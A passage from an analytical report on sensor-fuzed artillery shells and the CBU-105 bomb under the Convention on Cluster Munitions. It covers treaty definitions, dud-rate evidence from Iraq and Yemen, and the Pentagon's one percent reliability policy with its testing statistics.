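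Both readings therefore have some merit. Negotiators evidently had these shells in mind, and the shells did differ from the banned ones in ways that matter to civilians. The claim that such weapons had caused no harm is the weaker part of the defence, because armies had hardly used them. The conference president said the ban covered every type used in war, but one such weapon, an American shell called SADARM, had seen combat in Iraq in 2003. It has two submunitions of 13.6 kg and, by Jenzen-Jones's assessment, meets all five conditions.

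### Performance in use

SADARM's record is the closest thing to early field evidence for this kind of shell. American forces fired 108 SADARM shells in Iraq and credited them with destroying 48 vehicles, or somewhat more than one for every five submunitions. These figures come from two officers of the artillery unit involved, who were enthusiastic about the weapon, and do not include a dud rate. At least one submunition failed, and Human Rights Watch photographed it. The US Army had already stopped buying SADARM in fiscal year 2000, largely because it was expensive and its submunitions were unreliable.

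Even less is public about BONUS and SMArt. Jenzen-Jones wrote in October 2021 that neither had been used in combat. KNDS's undated product page, *155mm Bonus*, describes the Mk II's hit probability as "combat proven" by the French army but gives no place, date or figures. The French may have used it in combat after he wrote, or Jenzen-Jones may have missed an earlier use.

Germany has donated some of its SMArt shells to Ukraine, according to *SMArt 155*. There appears to be no published count of hits, duds or civilian casualties for either shell there. The main international survey of cluster munitions, ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), recorded more than 1,200 casualties from them in Ukraine since February 2022. It probably doesn't count casualties from shells that fall outside the definition, which makes it harder to learn whether the exclusion was justified.

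The makers' figures come from firing ranges. EDR Magazine reports that Germany and Switzerland fired 331 SMArt shells between 1999 and 2012, in addition to those used to qualify the design, and found a dud rate below 0.6 percent. That would mean at most three duds among the shells' 662 submunitions. The rate might have been lower if the testers hadn't switched off the last safety mechanism to protect people on the range. Three duds in a sample this size are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.3 percent, so the result is good but doesn't firmly establish a rate below one percent. Rheinmetall reports that the shell "functioned perfectly" in several trials. BAE Systems claims that BONUS hits at least one target per shell but doesn't give the test conditions, and its datasheet has no dud rate.

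The M85 also did well in tests, and Jenzen-Jones warns that some makers' figures for sensor-fuzed submunitions may not hold on the battlefield. But SMArt would leave fewer duds than Germany's old 63-bomblet shells even if its submunitions failed as often in combat as the M85 did at the Lebanese sites, about one time in ten. If both types failed at that rate, ten SMArt shells, with two submunitions each, would leave two duds on average, while ten of the old shells would leave 63.

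An army could cancel out this advantage by firing about 30 times as many shells, but it would have little reason to. In 2002 an American official estimated that a BONUS shell cost $25,000 to $35,000 and a SMArt shell $50,000 to $60,000. The German army's artillery school calculated that destroying 18 enemy guns would take fewer than 150 SMArt shells, or more than 20,000 conventional ones. The German army is the SMArt shell's main customer, so the school's estimate may be generous. If one in ten submunitions failed, those 150 shells, which carry two each, would leave about 30 duds.

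### The case for keeping them, and the objections

The states parties that hold these shells include Germany, Switzerland and Australia for SMArt, and France, Norway and Sweden for BONUS. Finland and Greece, which never joined the Convention, each hold one of the two types, and the US Army buys BONUS, as BAE Systems (2018) announced. The legal argument for the states parties is that a munition that meets the five conditions is not a cluster munition, so they do not have to destroy these shells. German defence officials were already making this distinction in 2008, according to *SMArt 155*.

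Before the treaty, Australia's Defence Department made a fuller case for advanced cluster munitions. It argued that older ones were unreliable and could not find targets, while advanced ones discriminated better and did less harm to people outside the vehicles they attacked. France and Sweden do not seem to have published a comparable argument for BONUS since 2008. Sweden has ordered more of the shells, according to BAE Systems' *Swedish Army selects Bofors 155mm BONUS munition*.

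Campaigners disputed the Australian view at the time. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* (2004–07), which sets out the Senate committee's findings, records disagreement over whether better technology would reduce the harm to civilians. Critics of SMArt still argue that its effects on civilians resemble those of cluster munitions. The area covered gives them some support. A BONUS submunition searches up to 32,000 square metres, roughly two to three times the 10,000 to 18,000 square metres over which, by Borrie's figures, an Ogre shell scattered its bomblets. The shells are also unguided, and the Convention does not require them to be accurate. The reply is that an Ogre shell's bomblets could explode at 63 points in its area, regardless of what was there, while a BONUS shell attacks at most two objects.

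The outcome then depends on which objects the sensors select. Jenzen-Jones reports that newer models are better at telling military vehicles from civilian ones, but that most existing types have only a limited ability to do so. The treaty does not require the target to be military, and software partly determines which targets the shell selects. Diehl's 2008 presentation proposed a rocket version of SMArt whose software an army could change at a depot or on the launcher. A government could therefore approve a design under the Convention and later widen the range of vehicles it attacks without changing any of the listed features. No public field data show how often either shell selects the wrong vehicle, so this objection remains largely unanswered.

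McGrath, whom Jenzen-Jones quotes, objected in 2009 that neither the number nor the weight of submunitions "can be shown to avoid indiscriminate area effects" or to reduce the danger from duds. The objection is valid when a sensor picks the wrong target, but it is too strong about duds, because a shell with two submunitions can leave at most two duds.

Bomb-disposal experts broadly agree that sensor-fuzed duds are less dangerous than older ones, but the safety features that reduce the danger also make the duds easier to collect and reuse. In Syria, the armed group Jabhat al-Nusra issued a video on the value of repurposing unexploded submunitions, including Russian sensor-fuzed ones.

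The Cluster Munition Coalition, which had wanted no exceptions in Dublin, does not appear to be campaigning to have the two shells banned. Rheinmetall reports that the Coalition "clearly states" that SMArt is not a cluster munition. A manufacturer's account of the Coalition's position needs checking, but the Coalition's own Monitor is consistent with it. The Monitor lists Germany, France and Sweden as former producers of cluster munitions, although companies there still sell these shells.

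### Looking for designs made to fit the exclusion

No state party or company based in one is known to have developed a new munition since 2008 to fit the five-part exclusion. The *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* found no confirmed case of a state party producing new cluster munitions since the Convention took effect in August 2010. Handicap International's *Faktenblatt* (2026), which draws on the 2026 edition of the Monitor, lists 18 states that still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, all outside the treaty.

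These surveys cannot settle the question, however, because they count cluster munitions as the treaty defines them, so a weapon that met the five conditions would not appear in them. The 2025 Monitor discusses some new weapons that may or may not fall under the definition, but they are all American. Makers' documents and the trade press are more useful and offer a few candidates.

The rocket version of SMArt comes closest to a weapon designed to fit the exclusion. Wich presented it in April 2008, a month before the Dublin conference, as a replacement for the bomblet rockets and shells that governments were about to ban. A guided rocket would carry four SMArt submunitions, each with a different parachute and a new arming system. The prospect of a ban was plainly part of the sales pitch, but Diehl had shown the idea a year earlier, before anyone had drafted the final conditions, and the submunition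 was already in production. Jenzen-Jones mentions the rocket but names no army that uses it.

The change would probably have reduced the harm. According to Handicap International, a salvo from the launcher can scatter up to 8,000 bomblets. A full load of twelve rockets would have released 48 SMArt submunitions. Still, Diehl was offering a weapon for more than single targets. Wich put "Area Effects required" on one slide and, on others, promoted SMArt for use against light armour as well as tanks.

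SMArt is returning to production after a long gap. GIWS decided on this in late 2017, and the first phase was to replace components that suppliers no longer made. Shephard Media's *GIWS waits for green light on SMArt 155 munition Phase 2* attributes the decision to the limited shelf life of the existing stock. Foss, in *New serial production of SMArt 155 slated for 2024*, reported plans to make shells for the German army from 2024 to 2027. The new electronics may measure height more precisely, but nothing suggests that GIWS changed the number or weight of the submunitions to suit the treaty. Later versions of BONUS are not new designs either. Work on the Mk II began in 2001, and in 2007 the makers announced a Mk III that was to accept firing commands by remote control.

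Jenzen-Jones mentions a SMArt warhead, apparently developed by 2011, that would either fire several slugs or attack people, but could not establish the details. Such a warhead could make each submunition dangerous over a wider area without changing the number or weight of the submunitions. It is doubtful that it would still "engage a single target object."

Israel has not joined the Convention, but in 2020 the Israeli company Elbit told the peace organisation PAX that it had stopped making the submunition for its cancelled M999 shell, "as well as all other munitions that are prohibited under the Convention". It did not claim that the shell was exempt. China has a shell with two sensor-fuzed submunitions that would probably qualify for the exclusion if the submunitions deactivate themselves, but China has not joined the Convention either and had no legal need to meet its conditions.

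The lack of new designs is unsurprising, because the five conditions demand costly sensors and electronics, and armies that wanted such a shell could already buy BONUS or SMArt 155. A manufacturer can also avoid the definition by leaving out submunitions. Diehl appears to be doing this with the new long-range 155 mm shell it is adding to its product line. EDR Magazine's *Diehl* describes the shell as an "explosive projectile".

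## The Sensor Fuzed Weapon and what the United States claimed for it

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American bomb that does much the same job as BONUS and SMArt 155, but the Convention bans it because it carries too many submunitions and each is slightly too light. Outside investigators have examined its record in war, unlike that of the two shells.

### From the aircraft to the target

The bomb comes in two versions, the unguided CBU-97 and the CBU-105. The CBU-105 adds a tail kit that corrects for wind, so about half the bombs open within 26 metres of the intended point. CBU is the US Air Force's abbreviation for "Cluster Bomb Unit". Textron Systems, a Massachusetts company, began producing the weapon in 1992.

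In Jenzen-Jones's account, an explosive charge cuts the casing open in the air, and a gas bag pushes out ten BLU-108 canisters, five at a time. Each canister descends upright under a parachute. At a set height it drops the parachute, swings out four discs that Textron calls skeets, and fires a small rocket motor that makes it climb and spin. It then releases the skeets, which fly outwards and search the ground with an infrared sensor and a laser. When a skeet detects something that matches a vehicle, its explosive charge turns its copper face into a slug. Sixteen dimples around the edge of the copper form smaller slugs, which can hit people and unarmoured vehicles near the target.

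A skeet that finds no target explodes eight seconds after its release or about 15 metres above the ground. If it fails to explode, its battery runs out, which Textron says leaves it inert within minutes of landing. One bomb covers an area of about 150 by 365 metres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Forty skeets or ten canisters

Whether the Convention covers the bomb depends on which of its parts count as submunitions.

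| | Counted as skeets | Counted as canisters |
|---|---|---|
| Number (the exclusion requires fewer than ten) | 40 | 10 |
| Weight of each (the exclusion requires more than 4 kg) | 3.4 kg | 29–29.5 kg |
| Under 20 kg, as the general definition requires? | Yes | No |
| Result | Banned | Outside the Convention |

Ten canisters would be one more than the five-part exclusion allows. But the bomb would not need the exclusion, because its canisters are so heavy that it would fall outside the general definition, as the French APACHE missile does.

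Jenzen-Jones gives a weight of 3.4 kg for a skeet and 29 kg for a canister. American specifications list nearly the same weights, 7.5 pounds (3.4 kg) and 65 pounds (29.5 kg), and the half-kilogram difference for the canister has no legal effect.

Under Article 2(3), the skeets are the right thing to count. A skeet functions by detonating an explosive charge, as the definition of an explosive submunition requires, while a canister spins and releases the skeets. The canister uses explosive bolts to release them, but Jenzen-Jones doubts that the drafters had this in mind, since submunitions that scatter propaganda leaflets often use an explosive charge too.

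Each canister is a cluster munition in its own right, because it releases four explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kg. It fails the exclusion because they also weigh less than 4 kg each. So even if a defender of the bomb argued that the casing releases only canisters, not skeets, the aircraft would be dropping ten small cluster munitions in one casing instead of one large one, and the Convention bans both.

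The Pentagon nevertheless used to count canisters. A report it sent to Congress in 2004 listed 3,099 Sensor Fuzed Weapons with ten submunitions each, or 30,990, according to *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's profile of the United States. Counting the four skeets in each canister would have given 123,960. The report predates the Oslo process, so the Pentagon did not start counting this way to escape the treaty. The Boston Globe's 2009 article *Made in Mass., bomb stirs global debate* counted 40 projectiles per weapon but misstated the treaty's limit of nine as "10 bomblets or less".

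### What a legal version would have required

Textron's predecessor had patented the submunitions by 1979, so the treaty did not influence their design. But the design shows how much a manufacturer would have to change to make such a weapon legal.

Each skeet would have to be just over 0.6 kg heavier, an increase of about 18 percent, to exceed 4 kg. Jenzen-Jones points out that a BLU-108 canister with four skeets above that weight would not be a cluster munition under the Convention. An air force could drop such canisters one at a time, and ten of them could put 40 skeets over the same ground as one bomb does now. Some American proposals have looked at dropping single BLU-108s, but with the standard skeets, so the ban would still cover them.

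This is a weakness of the 4 kg minimum. It works well against submunitions as small as the M85, but a skeet is already so close to 4 kg that the minimum is a minor obstacle. The main deterrent would be the cost and inconvenience of carrying the canisters separately. The added weight would not make the skeets any safer for civilians, since the sensors and safety features could stay the same.

A manufacturer might go further and put ten of these legal canisters back into one casing. It could argue that the casing releases only canisters, which are too heavy to count as explosive submunitions, and that each canister passes the test on its own. Jenzen-Jones's approach would defeat this argument, because he applies the test to the whole munition, which would still contain 40 explosive submunitions. The purpose clause supports him, since the packaging doesn't change the area affected. But the text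 has no explicit rule for submunitions nested inside other munitions, and it defines "cluster munition" and "explosive submunition" in terms of each other.

Textron does not seem to have tried either option. According to the Boston Globe, it instead campaigned for rival United Nations rules that would make the existing bomb easier to sell, with support from the Pentagon and the State Department. After 2007, the United States announced sales to India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. None of them had joined the Convention, so a compliant version would have had little extra appeal.

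### What American officials said

No US official appears to have claimed that smart cluster munitions in general, or the Sensor Fuzed Weapon in particular, fell outside the treaty. The common account that the United States took this position seems to combine several statements about different things.

The first came from Stephen Mull, the acting assistant secretary of state for political-military affairs, who briefed reporters on 21 May 2008, during the Dublin conference. Mull said that a ban would be impossible because the weapons were militarily useful, and called instead for "technological fixes" that would make them harmless after a conflict. AFP's *US opposes cluster bomb ban, backs 'technological fixes'* (2008) notes that Mull did not explain how these might work. Gollust's *US Wary of Pending Treaty Banning Cluster Munitions*, a Voice of America report, adds that Mull said makers could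 design bomblets to destroy themselves or become harmless soon after use.

Mull was proposing an alternative to the treaty, not interpreting its definition, which the negotiators in Dublin had not yet settled. He also warned that the treaty could prevent American warships from joining disaster relief, because US forces had cluster munitions in their inventory. In giving that warning, he assumed that the ban would cover American weapons.

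Another of Mull's remarks is hard to reconcile with what the government later said about the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. American law already forbade exports of cluster munitions without these protections. According to Gollust, Mull said that weapons meeting this requirement were still under development, so the United States in effect had an export ban. Yet Textron had been making the bomb for 16 years, and a contract to supply it to the United Arab Emirates had been public since November 2007. Mull may have been simplifying, or officials may not yet have decided whether the bomb qualified.

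The Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* suggests how Mull's remark came to be associated with the treaty's definition. It describes the five-part exclusion as partly reflecting the American preference for better technology over a ban. But it also reports that, according to most experts, the American weapons of the time did not meet the conditions. (The discontinued SADARM shell was an exception.)

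In July 2008, after the Pentagon announced a new policy on duds, the US State Department sent its embassies answers to questions from Britain and Australia. *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008) said the US government used a "broad, generic definition" that covered any munition designed to release explosive submunitions. It gave the example of SMArt 155, a German shell that the United States would call a cluster munition, although the Dublin text did not.

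Of these statements, this one comes closest to the common account, but it is evidence against it. The officials accepted that one German smart weapon fell outside the treaty, but they did not claim that any American weapon was exempt, and their own definition was wider than the treaty's.

Later statements also treated the Convention as a ban that would hamper American forces. In talking points circulated later that year, the US State Department (2008) warned that joining could force US troops to fire many times more ordinary projectiles on some missions, with a greater risk to civilians. In November 2009 a State Department official said that the United States could not fully protect its security under the Convention's terms, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Even the Lexington Institute, a think tank that praised the Sensor Fuzed Weapon and wanted the treaty amended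 to allow it, wrote that the text would outlaw every cluster bomb in the American arsenal.

The word "compliant" may have added to the confusion. In 2011 the Pentagon agency that manages arms exports called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon the only cluster munition "with a compliant submunition". The agency was referring to an American dud limit of one percent, not to the Convention.

### What Textron said

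Textron came closer to denying that the Convention's definition applied. Jenzen-Jones reports that the company does not regard the skeets as submunitions. If that were right, only the canisters would count as submunitions, and they would be too heavy for the Convention to cover. But the Convention has its own definition, so what a manufacturer calls a part does not affect whether the weapon is covered.

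Textron's marketing also placed the bomb among cluster munitions. In an announcement in DefenseMirror's *TDS Receives 257M contract for SFW from US Air Force*, the company called it the only air-delivered weapon to meet the Pentagon's strict limit on duds "for cluster munitions". UPI (2009) described it in similar terms after a series of flight tests. Textron's announcement also said the engineers had eliminated "the risk of unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording echoes the promise that began the Oslo process, so Textron was in effect claiming that its bomb met the treaty's aim, whether or not it met the five conditions.

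The Lexington Institute's figures partly support that argument. By its account, one Sensor Fuzed Weapon could reliably destroy an air-defence site that would otherwise take 16 older bombs with a total of 3,200 submunitions. At a dud rate of 6 percent, those older bombs would leave about 190 duds. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, with a dud rate below one percent, would leave fewer than one on average, and even if a quarter of its skeets failed, it would leave only ten. This comparison assumes that a commander would otherwise use older cluster bombs, but they might use guided bombs without submunitions or call off the attack.

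The Convention can also be criticized for how it treats accuracy. Jenzen-Jones considers the CBU-105 the most precisely delivered of the five weapons he assessed, but the Convention bans it and allows the unguided BONUS and SMArt 155.

### Iraq in 2003

American forces first used the bomb in combat during the invasion of Iraq. In April 2003, US special forces and Kurdish fighters advancing on Kirkuk met resistance along a four-kilometre ridge, where the defenders had armoured vehicles, artillery, trucks and infantry. John Knight, who was directing air strikes, asked for 16 CBU-105s. Knight later said that they had destroyed more in about five minutes than 16 ordinary bombs could have, and that they had "a zero dud rate".

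Both comments come from Textron's promotional material, and Jenzen-Jones notes that evidence from real use contradicts the second. Human Rights Watch (2016) reports that multiple failures in Iraq left unexploded ordnance but does not give a number. The bombs at Kirkuk carried 640 skeets between them, so six duds there would still have been consistent with a dud rate below one percent. The failures in Iraq therefore disprove Knight's claim but not Textron's.

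### Yemen from 2015

In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi forces in Yemen. Human Rights Watch, which chairs the American branch of the Cluster Munition Coalition, documented six attacks with CBU-105s between April 2015 and February 2016. At three of the sites, photographs or witnesses' accounts show that skeets had failed. The last column of the table gives the number of bombs the coalition would have had to drop for those failures to be one percent of the skeets.

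| Attack | Failed skeets | Signs of how many bombs fell | Bombs needed for a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Amar, 27 April 2015 | At least 4 | About 40 parachutes, suggesting 4 bombs | 10 |
| Sanhan, 21 May 2015 | At least 20 | At least 11 canisters, so at least 2 bombs | 50 |
| Amran, 15 February 2016 | At least 9 | At least 5 canisters, so at least 1 bomb | 23 |

The evidence is best for Amran, where the bombs landed near a cement factory's quarry. Workers photographed one canister with all four skeets still attached, two canisters with two each, and another skeet loose on the ground. A photograph from al-Amar shows a canister with all four skeets. The figure for Sanhan comes from the memory of a guard at the compound the coalition attacked, according to an earlier Human Rights Watch account. But a photographer later found the canisters there and photographed one with all its skeets attached.

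Human Rights Watch did not calculate a failure rate, and nobody outside the coalition knows how many bombs it dropped, but witness accounts allow a rough estimate. Witnesses at al-Amar and al-Hayma, two of the six attack sites, described about 40 parachutes at each, which suggests four bombs per attack. If the coalition used four bombs in all six attacks, it released 960 skeets, and the 33 known failures come to 3.4 percent. For the rate to be one percent, the coalition would have had to drop more than 80 bombs in the six attacks, and no witness described anything on that scale.

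The estimate could be too high because, as in Lebanon, investigators were more likely to miss attacks that left no duds. It could also be too low, because no trained team seems to have searched these sites as thoroughly as the M85 researchers searched theirs, and some duds may have gone unreported.

The 33 failures are also hard to compare with the advertised rate because the American limit applies only to submunitions that fail "after arming". A skeet cannot arm until its canister has spun fast enough to release it, so a skeet still attached when the canister hits the ground never armed. At least 16 of the 33 were still attached. Textron could exclude them and still follow the wording of the American rule. The other 17 would be 1.8 percent of the estimated total, and some of those may not have armed either. The evidence from Yemen is therefore good reason to doubt the claimed rate, but does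 not strictly disprove it.

The distinction between armed and unarmed skeets affects the advertised rate more than it affects people who live nearby. An unarmed skeet is less likely to explode when someone picks it up, and bomb-disposal specialists told Jenzen-Jones that the weapon's duds are "orders of magnitude safer" than those of other types. But an unarmed skeet still contains explosive, and someone has to find and destroy it.

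### Injuries from skeets that exploded

All the injuries that Human Rights Watch linked to CBU-105s happened during attacks, rather than when someone later disturbed a dud. The clearest case is al-Hayma, a port used by Houthi forces, the coast guard and local fishermen. On 12 December 2015, witnesses saw two groups of parachutes descend towards the port before the wind carried some of them towards a fishing village 1.5 km away. Explosions there injured a woman, her four-year-old daughter and a 15-year-old boy in their homes. Doctors amputated the woman's lower right leg.

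The CBU-105's guidance kit could not have prevented this, because it steers only the bomb. After the casing opens, the canisters drift with the wind. Self-destruction does not protect anyone underneath either, because the skeet avoids becoming a dud by exploding above whatever is there. Jenzen-Jones asks whether such a warhead also fires its slug when it self-destructs without a target, but does not answer.

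Human Rights Watch found no sign of armoured vehicles, damaged or intact, in any of the attacks it documented. Without vehicles, the sensors have little to select, and a bomb that works perfectly produces 40 explosions spread over several hectares. The number of submunitions then determines the number of explosions. BONUS or SMArt 155 would produce two per shell, and the largest load the exclusion permits would produce nine. This is a reason for the treaty's limit on submunitions that nobody offered in the Dublin debate, and it answers part of McGrath's objection.

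### The replies and the end of production

The coalition's spokesman, Brigadier General Ahmed Asiri, told CNN in January 2016 that the coalition had used the CBU-105 once, in Hajjah governorate in April 2015, against vehicles and "not indiscriminately". None of the six attacks that Human Rights Watch documented took place in Hajjah, but local people had told its researchers about a strike in that area on a military truck with a family inside.

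The United Arab Emirates also owned the bomb but denied using it in Yemen. In April 2016 one of its diplomats told the Cluster Munition Coalition that the country was not using CBU-105s because the Convention banned them. The Emirates had not joined the Convention, but they read its definition the same way the campaigners did.

Textron's spokesman, David Sylvestre, said the weapons were "not intended to target human beings at all" and were made to attack armoured vehicles. This fairly describes the sensors, but the warhead's sixteen smaller slugs widen the area in which it can kill people near a vehicle. Sylvestre also said "We're not in the plane", arguing that Textron was not responsible for where its customers dropped the bombs.

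American law required buyers of cluster munitions to agree not to use them where civilians were known to be present "or in areas normally inhabited by civilians". In May 2016 a senior Pentagon official admitted that the agreement with Saudi Arabia, and a handful of others, had left out the words about inhabited areas. The Saudi agreement therefore did not rule out an attack on a village if the pilots did not know that anyone was there.

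That same month, the Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia because of evidence of civilian casualties. In June the House of Representatives rejected, by 216 votes to 204, an amendment that would have barred the use of government funds to authorise such transfers, according to *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016). Protesters also gathered outside the Rhode Island headquarters of the manufacturer, Textron, and police arrested three who had chained themselves to the front doors.

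On 30 August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making the bomb by March 2017. It told investors that orders had fallen and that "the current political environment" made it difficult to get sales approved. The United States had not budgeted for new cluster munitions since 2007, so the company depended on exports. In AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016), Sylvestre defended the weapon as reliable and "in full compliance" with Pentagon policy and American law, a claim that did not cover compliance with the Convention.

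The treaty probably contributed to this outcome by making cluster munitions harder to defend in public, but Textron's explanation points to American politics. The immediate cause of the suspension was the bomb's use in Yemen, and a version with heavier skeets would have been open to the same objections after an attack like the one on al-Hayma. The US Air Force still has CBU-105s. It is gradually replacing its older area weapons with bombs that scatter fragments from a single warhead and contain no explosive submunitions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

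## The Pentagon's one percent rule and the weapons built after it

The Pentagon policy that Textron cited in defence of its bomb required that, after 2018, American forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than one percent of their submunitions unexploded. Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed it on 19 June 2008, three weeks after governments adopted the Convention in Dublin. *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2008) presents the limit as a "viable alternative" to a complete ban. In it, a Pentagon spokeswoman argued that a cluster bomb would hurt fewer civilians than a more destructive weapon if, for example, the target were on the roof of an occupied building.

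William Cohen, an earlier defense secretary, had already applied a one percent limit in 2001 to submunitions that went into full production from fiscal year 2005, although the Pentagon could grant waivers. Gates extended the limit to weapons already in the stockpile, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) notes that nobody could waive the new requirement. According to Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, the Pentagon thought only the Sensor Fuzed Weapon met the limit. Compliance would therefore have meant giving up more than 99.9 percent of a stockpile that held about 728 million submunitions in 2004.

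On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. Commanders may now approve the use of the older weapons until the military has enough replacements, with no deadline for getting them. In his memorandum, Shanahan cited years of low spending on replacements and the new capabilities of potential adversaries. The new policy kept the one percent limit as one of three ways for a new purchase to qualify.

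### Three tests, any of which will do

| Test for new purchases | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | No more than 1% of submunitions fail to detonate "once properly dispensed" | The number and weight of submunitions, and how they find targets |
| Features | Each submunition has four safety features | All of the above, and how often submunitions fail |
| Treaty | The Convention did not prohibit the munition on the date of the policy | How often submunitions fail |

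The features test is stricter than the Convention in some ways. A submunition must depend on an internal power source, such as a battery, and must have an electronic self-destruct mechanism. If it arms but fails to explode, it must become permanently inoperable within 15 minutes, whereas the Convention sets no time. If it never arms, it must not be able to explode when handled. That last feature would have helped in Lebanon, where many M85 duds had never armed. But the test doesn't limit the number of submunitions or require sensors that pick out a target.

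A weapon must meet all five of the Convention's conditions, but under the Pentagon's policy it needs to pass only one test. Suppose a shell carries 60 submunitions and 5 percent of them fail. It carries too many submunitions to meet the Convention's conditions, and it fails the Pentagon's failure-rate test. The Army may still buy it if every submunition has the four features, even though each shell will leave three duds on average.

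Letting a weapon qualify by passing any one of several tests also affects how often officials make mistakes. Suppose that each of three tests wrongly passes a dangerous weapon 10 percent of the time, and that the errors are independent. A dangerous weapon then gets through 0.1 percent of the time if it must pass all three tests, but 27 percent of the time if it can pass any one. If each test also wrongly rejects a safe weapon 10 percent of the time, requiring all three rejects 27 percent of safe weapons, while accepting any one rejects only 0.1 percent. Errors in real tests would overlap more than this, but a choice of tests still suits a buyer who worries more about losing a useful weapon than about fielding a dangerous one.

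The 2017 policy appears to still be in force as of December 2026. President Biden had not reviewed it by August 2022, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2022). *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*, by Basmaci and Chappell, traces the policy into 2026 and describes no replacement. In a separate decision in December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened the limits on antipersonnel landmines, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026).

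### What counts as a dud

American officials have described the one percent limit in several ways, which differ in what they count as a failure. The 2008 announcement referred to bomblets that "explode on contact". Read literally, this would count a submunition as a failure if it didn't explode on contact but destroyed itself seconds later, even though it left nothing behind. The export law counts only failures "after arming", and the 2017 policy counts only submunitions that the shell or canister has properly dispensed.

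To see how much this can change the result, suppose an army fires 1,000 submunitions. Fifteen never leave their canister properly, ten leave it but fail to arm, and six arm but fail to explode.

| Way of counting | Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything a clearance team would find | 31 | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| After proper dispensing (2017 policy) | 16 | 985 | 1.6% |
| After arming (export law) | 6 | 975 | 0.6% |

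The same weapon would satisfy the export law but fail the Pentagon's failure-rate test, and it would leave people living nearby with 31 unexploded submunitions.

### How many trials a one percent claim needs

If one submunition in a hundred fails, the chance that a given one works is 0.99, and the chance that *n* in a row all work is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 100 trials that is 37 percent, so a perfect run of 100 says little. To support a rate below one percent with 95 percent confidence, the run must be long enough that a weapon with a rate of one percent would produce it less than 5 percent of the time:

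0.99^n < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. Each failure raises the number.

| Failures observed | Trials needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The standard is also hard to meet for submunitions with dud rates below the limit. A submunition with a true dud rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a dud. A manufacturer would need a much better submunition or a much larger test to be reasonably sure of passing.

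A tester might instead accept any weapon whose observed failure rate is one percent or less, such as one with three failures in 300 trials. But a weapon with a true failure rate of two percent would pass that 300-trial test about one time in seven, so it matters which standard the Pentagon applies. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the sample sizes or confidence level behind its decisions.

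Both calculations assume that failures are independent. Submunitions from one shell share the same spin and release, so a single fault may disable several. With nine submunitions per shell, a tester would need 34 shells to get 299 trials if every submunition failed independently, and 299 shells if all nine always worked or failed together. The true number lies somewhere between the two.

The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. The Congressional Research Service lists the age of the submunition, air temperature, mud and vegetation among the factors that affect reliability. It reports that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 percent, while clearance specialists have often found rates of 10 to 30 percent. Part of that gap could come from the mix of test conditions. If 240 submunitions land on hard ground without a failure and three out of 60 fail in mud, the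 combined rate is one percent, but the rate in mud is 5 percent. The export law requires a failure rate of no more than one percent "across the range of intended operational environments". Showing this separately for five kinds of ground would take 1,495 trials, even if none failed.

### Fragments in place of submunitions

The surest way for a weapon to avoid leaving unexploded submunitions is to carry none. The Army's older M26 rocket held 644 bomblets. Lockheed Martin developed the Alternative Warhead for the M26's guided successor, and it scatters tungsten fragments from a single explosive charge. Cluster Munition Monitor reports that the Pentagon's 2017 budget paid for 1,068 of the 43,560 warheads planned. The Air Force is making the same change with its newer fragmentation bombs. It also has the CBU-107, a bomb that drops solid, non-explosive rods. In 2011 the Pentagon's arms export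 agency said that the restrictions on selling cluster munitions did not cover the CBU-107.

A single warhead can still fail, but it leaves one large object instead of many small ones. At a 5 percent failure rate, 100 of the new rockets would leave five unexploded warheads, while 100 M26 rockets would leave 3,220 unexploded bomblets. The new rocket falls outside both the Convention and the one percent rule because it no longer carries the bomblets that cause the problem. Its fragments still cover an area, and anyone there is in as much danger as the soldiers it is meant to hit.

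Some manufacturers had a commercial interest in a strict rule, because a firm that has developed a safer product loses some of its advantage when the government lets the older one stay in service. Orbital ATK, an American company that had made rocket motors for the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, offered the Army a 155 mm shell with a single fragmentation warhead. In March 2018 it sponsored a report that criticised the relaxed policy, partly on the grounds that continued reliance on cluster weapons would hold back American defence technology. That argument could be right despite the company's interest in it.

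### The BONUS purchase and the treaty test

In April 2018 the Army ordered 1,250 BONUS shells for $71 million, or about $57,000 each. The Convention does not prohibit BONUS, so it passes the Pentagon's treaty test regardless of its dud rate. Without that test, the Army would have had to show that BONUS had a low dud rate or all four safety features, because American officials defined cluster munitions more broadly than the Convention does.

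The Army had chosen the shell before Shanahan signed the new policy. Peter Burke of the Army described a plan to buy BONUS as one of three stopgaps while the Army developed its own replacement shells. His article, *The king of battle gets stronger* (2017), appeared in October, about six weeks before the policy. The drafters may have added the treaty test with BONUS in mind, but the dates show only that the test suited a purchase already under way.

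There is a reasonable case for exempting such a shell from the failure-rate test. With two submunitions per shell, 299 trials would take 150 shells, which would cost about $8.5 million at the contract price and equal 12 percent of the order. BONUS also reduces the danger from duds by carrying so few submunitions, and this does not depend on a manufacturer's test results. But it attacks vehicles and could not replace the older shells against infantry, so the Army looked for another weapon to do that.

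### Four submunitions or sixty

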